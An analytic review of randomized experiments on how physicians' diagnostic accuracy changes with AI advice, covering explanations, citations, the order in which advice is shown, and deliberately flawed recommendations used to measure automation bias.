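If a model diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly and a physician follows it in 90 per cent of those 80 cases, she gets 72 right. If she also finds the correct diagnosis in 30 per cent of the other 20, she gets 6 more, for a total of 78. She has corrected six of the model's errors but rejected eight of its right answers, so she diagnoses two fewer patients correctly than the model does alone.

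The formula also gives the point at which she overtakes the model:

r > p × (1 − a) / (1 − p)

In the example, r would have to exceed 0.40. This becomes harder as the model improves, because she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she could change to wrong ones.

Overriding a wrong diagnosis raises r only if the physician then finds the right one. Spitzer and colleagues report how often radiologists overrode wrong diagnoses but not r, though an upper limit can be worked out from their other figures. With a chain of thought, p was 0.80 and a averaged about 0.92, so p × a was about 0.74. GPT-4 alone was right 80 per cent of the time and did better than every group of radiologists, so (1 − p) × r was at most 6 points and r can't have been much above 0.3. The radiologists rejected about 70 per cent of the wrong diagnoses, so more than half of those rejections must have ended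 in another wrong diagnosis.

The same calculation for the bare diagnosis, with p at 0.75 and a at about 0.89, gives 0.67. The 7-point gap between 0.74 and 0.67 is nearly all of the measured 7.2-point advantage, so the two groups got about the same benefit from correcting GPT-4's errors. The chain-of-thought group did better because GPT-4 gave it more right answers and its physicians accepted a slightly larger share of them.

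Spitzer and colleagues instead think the reasoning made radiologists better at judging whether GPT-4 was right, so that they followed good advice and overrode bad advice. The figures fit both parts of this explanation when the reasoning is compared with the differential, but only the part about following good advice when it is compared with the diagnosis alone.

Even that part is doubtful evidence that radiologists checked the reasoning. If they had, errors in the reasoning should have made them more suspicious of the diagnosis. But they accepted correct diagnoses 94.0 per cent of the time when the chain of thought contained errors and 90.8 per cent when it did not. These were different cases, so the comparison is rough, but radiologists seem to have judged the diagnosis more than the reasoning.

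GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote a chain of thought and in 15 when it did not. That one case accounts for between 3 and 4.5 of the 7.2 points, depending on how many radiologists would have solved it anyway. The researchers ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.7, a setting at which the same prompt can produce different answers, so another run might have removed or reversed the one-case difference.

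### Small groups and matched cases

GPT-4's accuracy differed between the formats, so Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of a better answer. After they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, physicians' odds of answering correctly were still 1.7 times as high with a chain of thought as with the bare diagnosis (1.1 to 2.5), and 2.8 times as high as with the differential.

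The researchers also separately analysed the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, in both diagnosis and explanation. In these cases, the chain of thought had no significant advantage. Accuracy was 94.0 per cent with it, 95.8 per cent with the differential, 89.6 per cent with the bare diagnosis and 77.6 per cent without help.

This is a cleaner comparison than the statistical adjustment because every group received equally good advice on the same patients. But the percentages and group sizes are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and the high scores suggest that GPT-4 was right in all of them. The comparison can therefore show whether radiologists accept good advice in every format, which they mostly do, but not whether a chain of thought helps them reject bad advice. Spitzer and colleagues also point out that matching leaves out the cases in which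 the model's support made the most difference.

With 23 to 30 radiologists in a group, a few unusually good ones could shift the average by several points. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and suggest that future studies have each physician try more than one format. The analysis also left out 55 of the 156 people who agreed to take part, mostly because they didn't finish. If more of the weaker radiologists quit when shown a long chain of thought, the remaining group would look more accurate than it should.

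The 7.2-point difference had a P value of 0.040, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4 times in 100. It would no longer be statistically significant after the usual corrections for comparing four groups in six pairs. The chain of thought's advantages over no help and over the differential would remain significant. Specialists reading cases from their own field also did better with the chain of thought than with no help, by 13 points.

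The experiment gives fairly good evidence that radiologists diagnose more accurately with GPT-4's chain of thought than with no AI assistance, and that a ranked list can lead them to a wrong diagnosis when its first item is wrong. The evidence that the reasoning itself caused the improvement is much weaker.

### Reasons for another model's diagnosis

Xu, Hu and colleagues first released the skin disease experiment as a 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which is a separate study from Xu and Wu's *Do I Trust the AI?*. *Nature Medicine* published the experiment in August 2026 under a new title. The abstract in Stanford's *All Publications* has the same numbers of physicians and lay people and the same main finding as the preprint, but makes a weaker claim about the order in which people see the AI's answer. The detailed results below come from the preprint.

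Between June and September 2024, 153 primary care physicians each looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three diagnoses for each. They had no patient histories and could not examine the patients. The researchers trained a classifier that supplied a diagnosis for each photograph, and they chose the photographs so that it would be right about 79 per cent of the time. Some physicians saw only the classifier's diagnosis and a confidence score. Others also saw a heat map, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation.

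GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis and told it to briefly list the reasons for that diagnosis, including only criteria it was certain of. They did not ask for its own diagnosis, and when the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V received the wrong label. GPT-4V wrote its reasons after the classifier had finished, so they could not have been the classifier's reasoning. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 did explain its own diagnosis, although that does not guarantee that the explanation was faithful.

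Physicians' top-1 accuracy was 11.5 per cent before they used the AI and rose by an average of 21.5 points with it. The gain was 25.8 points when they saw only the prediction and 17.7 points when they also saw written explanations. The 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant. The interval for the effect of adding explanations ran from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better.

In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe nevertheless reported for MIT News that clinicians "performed best" when they saw only the prediction. The gains don't support this because, after adjustment, the physicians who would later see written explanations were already 7.0 points ahead before they had any help.

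| Shown with the prediction | Unaided start, compared with prediction-only group | Gain with AI | Final accuracy, compared with prediction-only group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 0 | 25.8 | 0 |
| Heat map | +6.0 | 21.6 | +1.8 |
| Similar images | +7.4 | 21.0 | +2.6 |
| Written explanation | +7.0 | 17.7 | −1.1 |

By the end, the physicians with written explanations were about 1 point behind those with the prediction alone, who were slightly behind the other two groups. These small differences don't mean much, because the 153 physicians were split among eight versions of the experiment, with about 19 in each. The written explanations did not visibly help physicians diagnose skin disease, though nobody has shown that they made diagnosis worse.

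### Little to lose

Wrong predictions barely changed physicians' accuracy, but that is not enough to support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that physicians were resilient to the AI's mistakes. A wrong prediction can lower accuracy only when the physician would otherwise have been right. If physicians would have been right 11.5 per cent of the time, their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 percentage points. The average would therefore have fallen only a little even if they had copied every wrong prediction.

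The formula suggests that physicians had a different problem, which was underusing the AI's correct diagnoses. Their final top-1 accuracy was about 33 per cent with an AI that was right in about 80 per cent of cases. If they were right in 11.5 per cent of the cases the AI missed, a is about 0.4, compared with about 0.9 among the radiologists, which means they put the AI's correct diagnosis first less than half the time. Top-3 accuracy rose much further, from 16.1 to almost 60 per cent, so they often added the AI's diagnosis to their list without moving it to the top. An explanation that gave them good grounds to move it up would have helped a great deal, but GPT-4V's explanations evidently didn't give them those grounds.

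Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students to check whether expertise made physicians more careful. They called someone deferential if that person was never right when the AI was wrong. The share of deferential people was about 7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. Deferential physicians had also been less accurate than other physicians before they saw the AI.

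This is a poor measure of deference on such a hard task. Each physician saw two or three wrong predictions. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 per cent of the time would have about a three in four chance of missing all of those cases and being labelled deferential. The deferential group therefore partly consists of people who are bad at recognizing skin disease, which would also explain their lower initial scores. The students may well have relied on the AI more, but this measure cannot distinguish reliance from lack of knowledge.

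The written explanations did bring physicians' confidence more in line with their accuracy. Without AI, the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08), but with written explanations the correlation was 0.49. This benefit held when the AI was wrong, whereas the other displays made the match worse in those cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder about it.

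This is an improvement in one part of calibration. The correlation shows that the more confident physicians were also more accurate, but not that their confidence was at the right level, since the correlation would be the same if they all overestimated their accuracy by 30 points. The result also comes from a small group. It could still be useful in a clinic, where a physician who knows which of her diagnoses are uncertain can order another test or refer the patient.

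### Lay people and persuasive text

Explanations had a clearer effect on the 623 lay people, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs in the spring of 2024. Their accuracy started at 69.7 per cent, so unlike the physicians' accuracy, it had plenty of room to fall. On the 10 images the AI got right, written explanations raised accuracy by 13.4 points, while the prediction alone raised it by 8.6. On the two it got wrong, written explanations lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, and the prediction alone lowered it by 14.6.

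Because the AI was usually right, lay people with written explanations improved the most overall, by 7.7 points. The written explanations added 4.8 points on cases the AI got right and subtracted 6.5 points on cases it got wrong. If these effects stayed the same with a less accurate AI, lay people would do better without the explanations once the AI was right less than about 58 per cent of the time.

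Written explanations did not differ significantly from the bare prediction when right and wrong predictions were analyzed separately. Overall, though, the text significantly widened the gap between what people gained from right predictions and what they lost from wrong ones. Dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, lay people gained more from poor written explanations than from poor heat maps or poorly matched images, which suggests that fluent prose was persuasive whatever its content.

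In one of the mistakes, for example, the classifier labeled an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V described its two halves as different in shape. The description was fair, and such asymmetry is a recognized warning sign. A dermatologist would know that harmless moles can look like this too, but someone who had just read a short guide to melanoma would probably not. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes how, when a patient arrives convinced of a false diagnosis, the physician has to work out the real one and also argue against the false one.

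### Showing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's diagnosis. In the human-first version, people diagnosed each image unaided, then revised their answer with the AI's help. In the AI-first version, they saw the AI's diagnosis with the image when they first answered, then reconsidered after the researchers hid the AI's diagnosis. Everyone therefore made two decisions and had seen the same information by the end.

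Whether people diagnosed first or saw the AI first made no clear difference to their final accuracy. Physicians who diagnosed first scored 2.0 points lower than those who saw the AI first, with an interval from 9.1 points lower to 5.0 points higher. Lay people who diagnosed first scored half a point higher than those who saw the AI first.

Xu and colleagues put more weight on deference. The share of deferential people was higher in most of the AI-first groups, by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people and by 19 points among physicians with written explanations. But the differences among lay people were not significant after adjustment, and order had no significant effect in the statistical model for physicians either. The physicians' figure is also flawed because weak diagnosticians count as deferential.

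The preprint's abstract went further, claiming that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. The published version's abstract, as it appears in Stanford's list, says only that seeing the AI first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The results fit this weaker claim much better.

### Do the two experiments disagree?

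Radiologists were 7.2 points more accurate when shown a chain of thought than when shown only a diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Primary care physicians were 8.1 points less accurate when shown a written explanation than when shown only a prediction (interval −20.7 to 4.4). A true benefit of about 3 points lies within both intervals, so the two results disagree less than the headline findings suggest.

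*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a similar result from testing the same 76 dermatologists with and without explanations. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) was 79.9 per cent with an AI's prediction alone and 82.7 per cent when they also had its explanation. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The AI was not a chatbot, so these results are only a rough guide to how a language model's reasons might affect accuracy.

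If the radiologists and the primary care physicians really did differ, the source of the explanations may be one reason. GPT-4V was told to justify whatever label it received, so its text had no room for doubt about the diagnosis. A model that reasons its way to a diagnosis might mention a finding that doesn't fit, and a physician could notice it. There is little sign in Spitzer and colleagues' figures that radiologists caught more errors this way, but only four of GPT-4's chains of thought led to a wrong diagnosis, too few to rule out such an effect.

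The physicians' own knowledge seems more important. The radiologists could solve well over half the cases without help, judging by the gains and GPT-4's own score. When a chain of thought described a finding on the scan, they could look for it and knew roughly what it meant. Most of the primary care physicians couldn't name the skin disease from the photograph, so they were less able to check the explanation. They could see that a rash had a scaly border, for example, but not know how much that favoured one disease over another.

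An experiment outside medicine fits this idea. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American admission test for law schools, with help from a model that was right 60 per cent of the time. People who saw explanations from a language model agreed with 89.2 per cent of the right answers and recovered from 47.5 per cent of the wrong ones. In the formula,

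0.60 × 0.892 + 0.40 × 0.475 = 0.725

which matches their measured accuracy of 72.5 per cent. They did better than the model alone and far better than people who saw only its answers, who scored 48.5 per cent.

An LSAT question contains almost everything needed to answer it, so a reader who doubts a step in an explanation can check it against the passage. This makes it possible for an explanation to raise both a and r, which none of the medical experiments has shown. In diagnosis, much of the evidence lies outside the text, in the image, the patient and the physician's knowledge of the disease. Explanations should help most when a physician can check them against something she can see or already knows. This is still a hypothesis, because no study has given physicians the same explanations for cases they could and could not check.

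### Citations as something to check

Citations give physicians more to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system they built to answer questions using passages it retrieves from dermatology guidelines and a textbook. In mid-2026, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, generated by the open model Llama-4 Scout, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and gave a final answer.

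Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Every physician had a second look and nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show how much of the gain the citations produced. It can show how physicians behaved when they found a citation convincing.

| | Physician thought a passage supported CORA | Physician thought no passage did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 | 17 of 50 |
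| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept her own answer | 8 of 23 | 23 of 25 |

Physicians gave up a correct answer about two times in three when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one, but almost never when the citations seemed not to support it. No passage can really have established a wrong answer, but Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

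The study does not establish that the citations caused physicians to defer to CORA. It did not randomize citation quality, and physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who were already unsure may have judged them more generously. The numbers for wrong answers are also small. But the pattern is close to what happened to lay people with written explanations, and it occurred among physicians working in their own specialty, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience since residency. Similarly, in a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

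### What average accuracy rewards

If an explanation makes physicians more likely to follow the model whether it is right or wrong, it raises a and lowers r. Average accuracy still rises if the increase in a, multiplied by p, is larger than the decrease in r, multiplied by 1 − p. When the model is right 80 per cent of the time, a one-point rise in a offsets a four-point fall in r. At 95 per cent, it offsets a nineteen-point fall.

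This matters more now than it did with GPT-4, because current models are right more often. Suppose a model is right in 90 per cent of cases. Without explanations, physicians follow it in 90 per cent of the cases it gets right and find the correct diagnosis in 40 per cent of the cases it gets wrong. Persuasive explanations raise the first figure to 97 per cent and lower the second to 10 per cent. Overall accuracy rises from 85.0 to 88.3 per cent, which would count as a success in a trial. But among the ten patients in every hundred whom the model misdiagnoses, physicians would now correctly diagnose one instead of four.

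More patients would get the right diagnosis overall, so this trade could be worth making. It would be a bad trade if the model's errors were unusually dangerous, or if the model became less accurate after the trial and physicians had lost the habit of catching its mistakes. To detect such a trade, researchers need to report how often physicians reach the right diagnosis when the model is wrong, and include enough wrong answers to measure that rate.

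## Should the physician or the model give the first opinion?

If a model wrongly suggests lung cancer for the man with the cough, and his physician reads this before forming her own view, she may anchor on the model's answer, searching the X-ray for signs of cancer and giving too little weight to the night sweats. But if she writes down "pneumonia" before a model correctly suggests tuberculosis, she may ignore the suggestion because it contradicts a decision she has already made.

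Physicians get concurrent help if they see the model's output while working out the diagnosis, and serial help if they see it only after making their own diagnosis, which they can then revise. Cusacovich and colleagues tested a concurrent assistant in Spain, while the physicians who used CORA worked serially. Neither study compared the two orders.

### The same vignettes in both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues did make that comparison in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, released as a preprint in June 2025 and published in 2026. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 American physicians (39 residents and 31 attendings), nearly all in internal medicine, spent an hour on up to six vignettes. Goh and colleagues had used the same vignettes and scoring grid in 2023.

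In the model-first group, 27 physicians pasted each vignette into a customized GPT-4 and could read its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. In the model-second group, 43 physicians first answered with the help of Google, UpToDate or similar resources. They then pasted the vignette and their answers into GPT-4, read its analysis, and kept or changed their answers. The researchers randomized sessions of up to five people rather than individuals, which may be why the groups differed so much in size.

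The customization consisted entirely of written instructions for GPT-4 to analyse the case independently and then compare its conclusions with the physician's. The comparison was a table listing each candidate diagnosis, its source (the physician, GPT-4 or both) and a summary of the evidence for and against it. For the man with the cough, such a table might list pneumonia as the physician's idea and note that antibiotics had failed. The model-second group saw the table straight after GPT-4's analysis, and the model-first group could choose to see it. Physicians in both groups could then discuss the case with GPT-4.

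| | Mean score | Gain over conventional resources (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | |
| GPT-4 second | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| GPT-4 first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% | |

Physicians scored about 3 points higher when GPT-4 gave its opinion first, but this difference could easily be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. Neither group differed significantly from GPT-4 alone, whose median score was 89.5 per cent.

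No separate group worked without GPT-4. The score for conventional resources comes from the model-second group's first answers, so the 6.8-point gain compares the same people before and after they used GPT-4. Some of that gain may come from reconsidering the cases. The 9.9-point gain compares two randomized groups, so it is better evidence that GPT-4 helped.

The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and the next steps, which would affect a patient most directly. The model-first group scored 8.9 per cent better on these (interval 1.1 to 16). This result is weaker than it looks because it was one of several secondary comparisons, and the researchers used a simple test that treats every case as independent, although each physician contributed about four cases.

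In the model-second group, scores on the same two parts rose in 52 cases after physicians consulted GPT-4 and fell in 12. Eleven of those 12 fell by one point out of four. So physicians who had committed to an answer were willing to change it, and usually changed it for the better. However, GPT-4's analysis shifted towards the answers they had pasted in, so the second opinion was less independent than the researchers intended.

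### Was it the comparison table?

Goh and colleagues had found almost no benefit from GPT-4 on these same vignettes. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to their customized version, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. But in their trial, a member of the research team also showed every group how to paste in the whole vignette, and only 8 per cent of the physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier trial. This fits the suspicion that physicians in 2023 benefited little from GPT-4 because they didn't give it enough information.

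The comparison table is a less likely explanation. The model-first group did at least as well even though the table was optional for them. GPT-4 also failed to produce the table in 10 per cent of the model-second cases. A third of the model-second physicians typed nothing beyond the required input, yet all of them changed at least one answer. To find out what the table adds, researchers would need a group that gets GPT-4's analysis without it.

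Newer models do seem to gain from combining opinions. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model pipelines that wrote opinions from the viewpoint of different specialists and then merged them into one report. With a structured format, the merged reports scored higher than the initial opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. GPT-5.6-Sol did best. However, every opinion came from a model, the merged reports took more computation, and another language model did the scoring, so these results don't show that a physician would benefit from having her opinion merged with a model's.

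### Corrected and spoiled diagnoses

If the physician answers first, researchers can count both the mistakes she corrects and the right diagnoses she gives up after seeing the model's answer. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* with PULSE, a system they built around a language model with further medical training. PULSE drafts eight lists of diagnoses, merges them into ten candidates and searches the research database PubMed for each one. It then uses a summary of the articles to choose its final diagnoses.

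The study used 82 real endocrinology cases, some involving diseases with an incidence below 1 in 100,000. Seventeen physicians (one senior specialist, eight junior specialists and eight residents) named a main diagnosis and three alternatives for each case. Five junior specialists made their own diagnoses before seeing PULSE's output, while three other junior specialists and three residents had it from the start.

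| | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Senior specialist alone | 65.9% |
| PULSE alone | 57.3% |
| Junior specialists alone | 34.6% |
| Residents alone | 23.4% |
| Five junior specialists, serial help | 47.6–56.1% |
| Three junior specialists, concurrent help | 45.1–59.8% |
| Three residents, concurrent help | 48.8–62.2% |

The gap was smaller on top-4 accuracy, where PULSE scored 79.3 per cent and the senior specialist 82.9 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, but one specialist's accuracy is a poor guide to how well senior specialists do in general.

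The five specialists who worked serially corrected between 35.4 and 47.2 per cent of their wrong diagnoses. Huang and colleagues show the share of right diagnoses they changed to wrong ones only as points on a graph, but the minimum share can be calculated for two of the five from the other figures. The specialist who corrected 47.2 per cent must have started with 29 right diagnoses and 53 wrong ones, of which she corrected 25. She would have finished with 54 right if she had kept all 29. Nobody in this group finished with more than 46, so she must have lost at least 8 of the 29, or 28 per cent. By the same reasoning, the specialist who corrected 35.4 per cent lost at least 5 of 34, or 15 per cent.

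All five still gained overall. But Huang and colleagues write that physicians "rarely switched from correct to incorrect diagnoses", which is hard to reconcile with a loss of more than a quarter. Some of the changes may be scoring errors, because GPT-5.1 checked whether each diagnosis matched the reference answer. It could have accepted one wording of a diagnosis and rejected another, which would distort the counts of both corrections and losses.

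Physicians changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones in a larger trial with a stronger model. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave complex kidney cases to 97 physicians, three quarters of them nephrologists (*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 2026). Of these physicians, 53 first answered each case, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and gave a final answer. The other 44 worked without AI. Physicians corrected their answer in 85 of the 178 cases (48 per cent) where they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. They changed only 1 of 69 right answers to a wrong one after a wrong suggestion.

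That last figure is reassuring, but it does not measure how likely a wrong suggestion is to mislead a physician. The 69 seem to be all the group's correct first answers, including those where GPT-5 was also right, so physicians may have had few chances to be misled. They more obviously lost accuracy by rejecting good advice. Their final top-3 accuracy was 57.5 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent in the group without AI and 77.1 per cent for GPT-5 alone.

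Only 25.4 per cent of the first answers in the GPT-5 group were right, about 12 points below the group without AI, although the physicians had similar backgrounds. This may be chance, or physicians may put less effort into an answer when they know that help is coming. If they do, requiring them to answer first may produce only a hasty first answer. Less effort could also make serial help look better than it is, in this trial and in that of Everett and colleagues, because the starting score would be too low.

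### Serial or concurrent help from PULSE

Surprisingly, Huang and colleagues found that physicians agreed with PULSE less when they saw its answer from the start (concurrent help) than when they saw it later (serial help). Each specialist and PULSE were both right or both wrong in 63 to 88 per cent of cases with concurrent help, and in 85 to 94 per cent with serial help.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the concurrent group used PULSE as one more source of information and kept their independence. That independence had a drawback. In 4 to 17 per cent of cases these physicians were right when PULSE was wrong, but in 7 to 24 per cent they were wrong when PULSE was right. These figures compare only whether each answer was right or wrong, so a physician and PULSE could count as agreeing when they had named two different wrong diseases.

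It's hard to draw any conclusion about order from so few people. Different physicians worked in each arrangement, and one unusually stubborn or trusting specialist could change the range. All three residents with concurrent help did about as well as the assisted specialists, even though residents alone averaged only 23 per cent. No resident received serial help, though, so we don't know whether they needed to see PULSE's answer first. The best resident beat PULSE by four cases out of 82, but with six people in the concurrent group, one of them could do this by luck.

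Broader research also leans towards concurrent help. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those in a sequential hand-off. A hand-off may mean that one party finishes before the other begins, which differs somewhat from asking a physician to commit to an opinion and then reconsider it.

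### Less agreement, or better judgement?

The clearest evidence on how committing to an answer first affects physicians comes from an older experiment with veterinary radiologists, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022). Nineteen radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An image classifier gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those it scored at 60 per cent or more. Eleven radiologists saw the classifier's output together with the X-ray. The other eight had to record their own answers before seeing the output.

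Radiologists who recorded their own opinion before seeing the AI's agreed with it on 89 per cent of findings, compared with 91 per cent for those who saw the AI's opinion from the start. The gap is small partly because most findings were absent and the form defaulted to "no". It was larger for findings the AI flagged. Radiologists who gave their opinion first also reported 65 per cent of these, compared with 71 per cent for the others.

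The AI's flag seems to have influenced what radiologists reported, beyond the effect of the confidence score. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 20 per cent of the findings that scored just below the flagging threshold and 48 per cent of those just above it. Those who gave their own opinion first reported 25 and 40 per cent. Anchoring was weakest for findings that need urgent care, where it would have done most harm. Radiologists reported 67 per cent of these flagged findings when they saw the output immediately and 65 per cent when they saw it after giving their own opinion. For less urgent flagged findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent.

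The radiologists almost never changed their minds after committing to an answer. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, including only about 5 per cent of those that conflicted with the AI. The nephrology trial shows that this isn't inevitable, though its 48 per cent counts only cases where the model was right. The radiologists were also doing a familiar task with a classifier that gave results without explanations, whereas the nephrology physicians had failed to solve most of their cases at the first attempt.

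Testing whether committing to an opinion first improves judgement requires separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The table does this for findings on which radiologists usually agree, because the reference answers are most reliable there. Each finding is either present or absent, so a radiologist who is wrong when the AI is wrong must have agreed with it.

| | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Difference |
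|---|---|---|---|
| AI shown with the X-ray | 96% | 38% | 58 points |
| Radiologist committed first | 94% | 34% | 60 points |

Commitment mainly lowered radiologists' agreement with the AI, whether or not the AI was right. The difference in the last column grew by 2 points, well within the margin of error. It would have grown much more if commitment had made radiologists much better at telling good advice from bad. Xu and colleagues' finding that people deferred more when they saw the AI first would fit the same explanation, though that finding is itself statistically uncertain.

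Less agreement can still be useful if the AI is often wrong. In this experiment, seeing the AI's opinion first raised accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 when it was wrong. On these rough figures, having physicians commit to their own opinion first would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than two thirds of the time. The AI in this experiment was right about 94 per cent of the time across all findings.

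### What each order costs, and for whom

A resident facing rare diseases probably benefits most from seeing the model's answer early. She would diagnose few of these cases correctly alone, so a wrong suggestion would rarely replace a correct diagnosis, and the model may name a disease she would never have considered. Seeing the answer early could hurt her later, if she gets less practice at forming her own opinion. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure that.

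An experienced specialist has more to lose from anchoring on the model's opinion. PULSE tended to favour rare or complicated diseases and cancers, for example by attributing high calcium to cancer when long immobility had caused it. A specialist who has already thought of the simpler explanation should catch such errors more easily. The specialist may also have information about the patient that the model lacks. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* found that radiologists used a patient's clinical history less when they had AI advice. Some reduction makes sense, because the advice is itself evidence, but the actual reduction was about 2.6 times what the researchers' statistical benchmark justified.

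Yet specialists may also be the least willing to accept advice that arrives late. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation specialists), argues that delayed advice makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten senior experts' professional identity. Nobody tested this with PULSE, because its one senior specialist worked without help.

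The extra step does not have to take long. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in time, and Everett and colleagues found that it added about a minute and a half per case among physicians who followed the instructions. A bigger problem may be that physicians pay less attention to the advice. The veterinary radiologists found the AI useful for 17 per cent of images when they had committed first and 36 per cent when they had not, though this difference could be due to chance. When they had reported something the AI had not flagged, they were inclined to ask a colleague about 6 per cent of such findings if they had committed first and 11 per cent if they had not, so committing first seems to have made them less likely to treat disagreement with the AI as a warning.

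Another option is to show advice selectively. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard. AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. His team had found that 227 radiologists gained nothing on average from AI help because they gave it too little weight, and that help worked best when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident. The proposal depends on reliable estimates of both the clinician's and the AI's uncertainty, and a physician who is confident but wrong would never see the advice that could correct her.

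On current evidence, requiring physicians to give a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer is hard to justify as a way of improving their judgement. In the one experiment that measured this well, it made them agree with the model less, and when the model is accurate, it may lead them to reject more good advice than bad. However, recording the first diagnosis lets a hospital count how many diagnoses its physicians change from wrong to right after seeing the model's answer, and how many from right to wrong. The hospital can then notice if that balance shifts when the model changes.

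## What do physicians do when the model is wrong?

A good model gives so few wrong answers that most trials reveal little about how physicians respond to them. Qazi and colleagues therefore added deliberate errors to some of ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports their randomized trial, which ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Each of 44 physicians had 75 minutes for six vignettes. Half could consult unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations that contained errors in three of the six cases. Using the recommendations was optional, and all the physicians could also consult conventional resources.

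All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Those who received flawed advice still did much worse, averaging 73.3 per cent on a diagnostic reasoning rubric, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who received error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Top-1 accuracy was 76.1 per cent with flawed advice and 90.5 per cent with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

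These averages include three vignettes on which both groups had the same good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the three vignettes with flawed advice, where it was twice the average. Top-1 accuracy with flawed advice would then have been between 54 and 62 per cent. So the physicians probably still found the right diagnosis more than half the time when the advice was wrong, but with good advice they would have found it about nine times in ten.

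### Misled, or left without help?

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores of physicians given flawed advice to automation bias. Their design can't separate this from the simpler effect of having useful advice on only three cases instead of six. Those physicians would probably have scored lower even if they had spotted and ignored every planted error. The large gain in the earlier Pakistani trial suggests that useful advice can help physicians like these a lot. Measuring how far the errors misled physicians would require a third group that diagnosed the same cases without advice.

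The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because it too lacked an untrained comparison group, as Sánchez points out. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points instead of 14. Still, it is fairly clear that a hospital can't rely on a course alone to make a model's errors harmless, because physicians with 20 hours of training did not make up for the model's mistakes, whether they were misled or just short of help. The size of the loss is less certain, since the trial was small and its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, six more than the results cover.

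Researchers were testing physicians with planted errors before language models reached the clinic. Sánchez recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

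| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced. A hospital that tested its radiologists only with good advice would miss this difference. The size of the drop in accuracy is a poor estimate of what would happen in practice, because real systems make fewer errors and no patient depended on these ratings. The drop is also the difference between results with good advice and results with bad advice, so it is ambiguous in the same way as the result from Pakistan.

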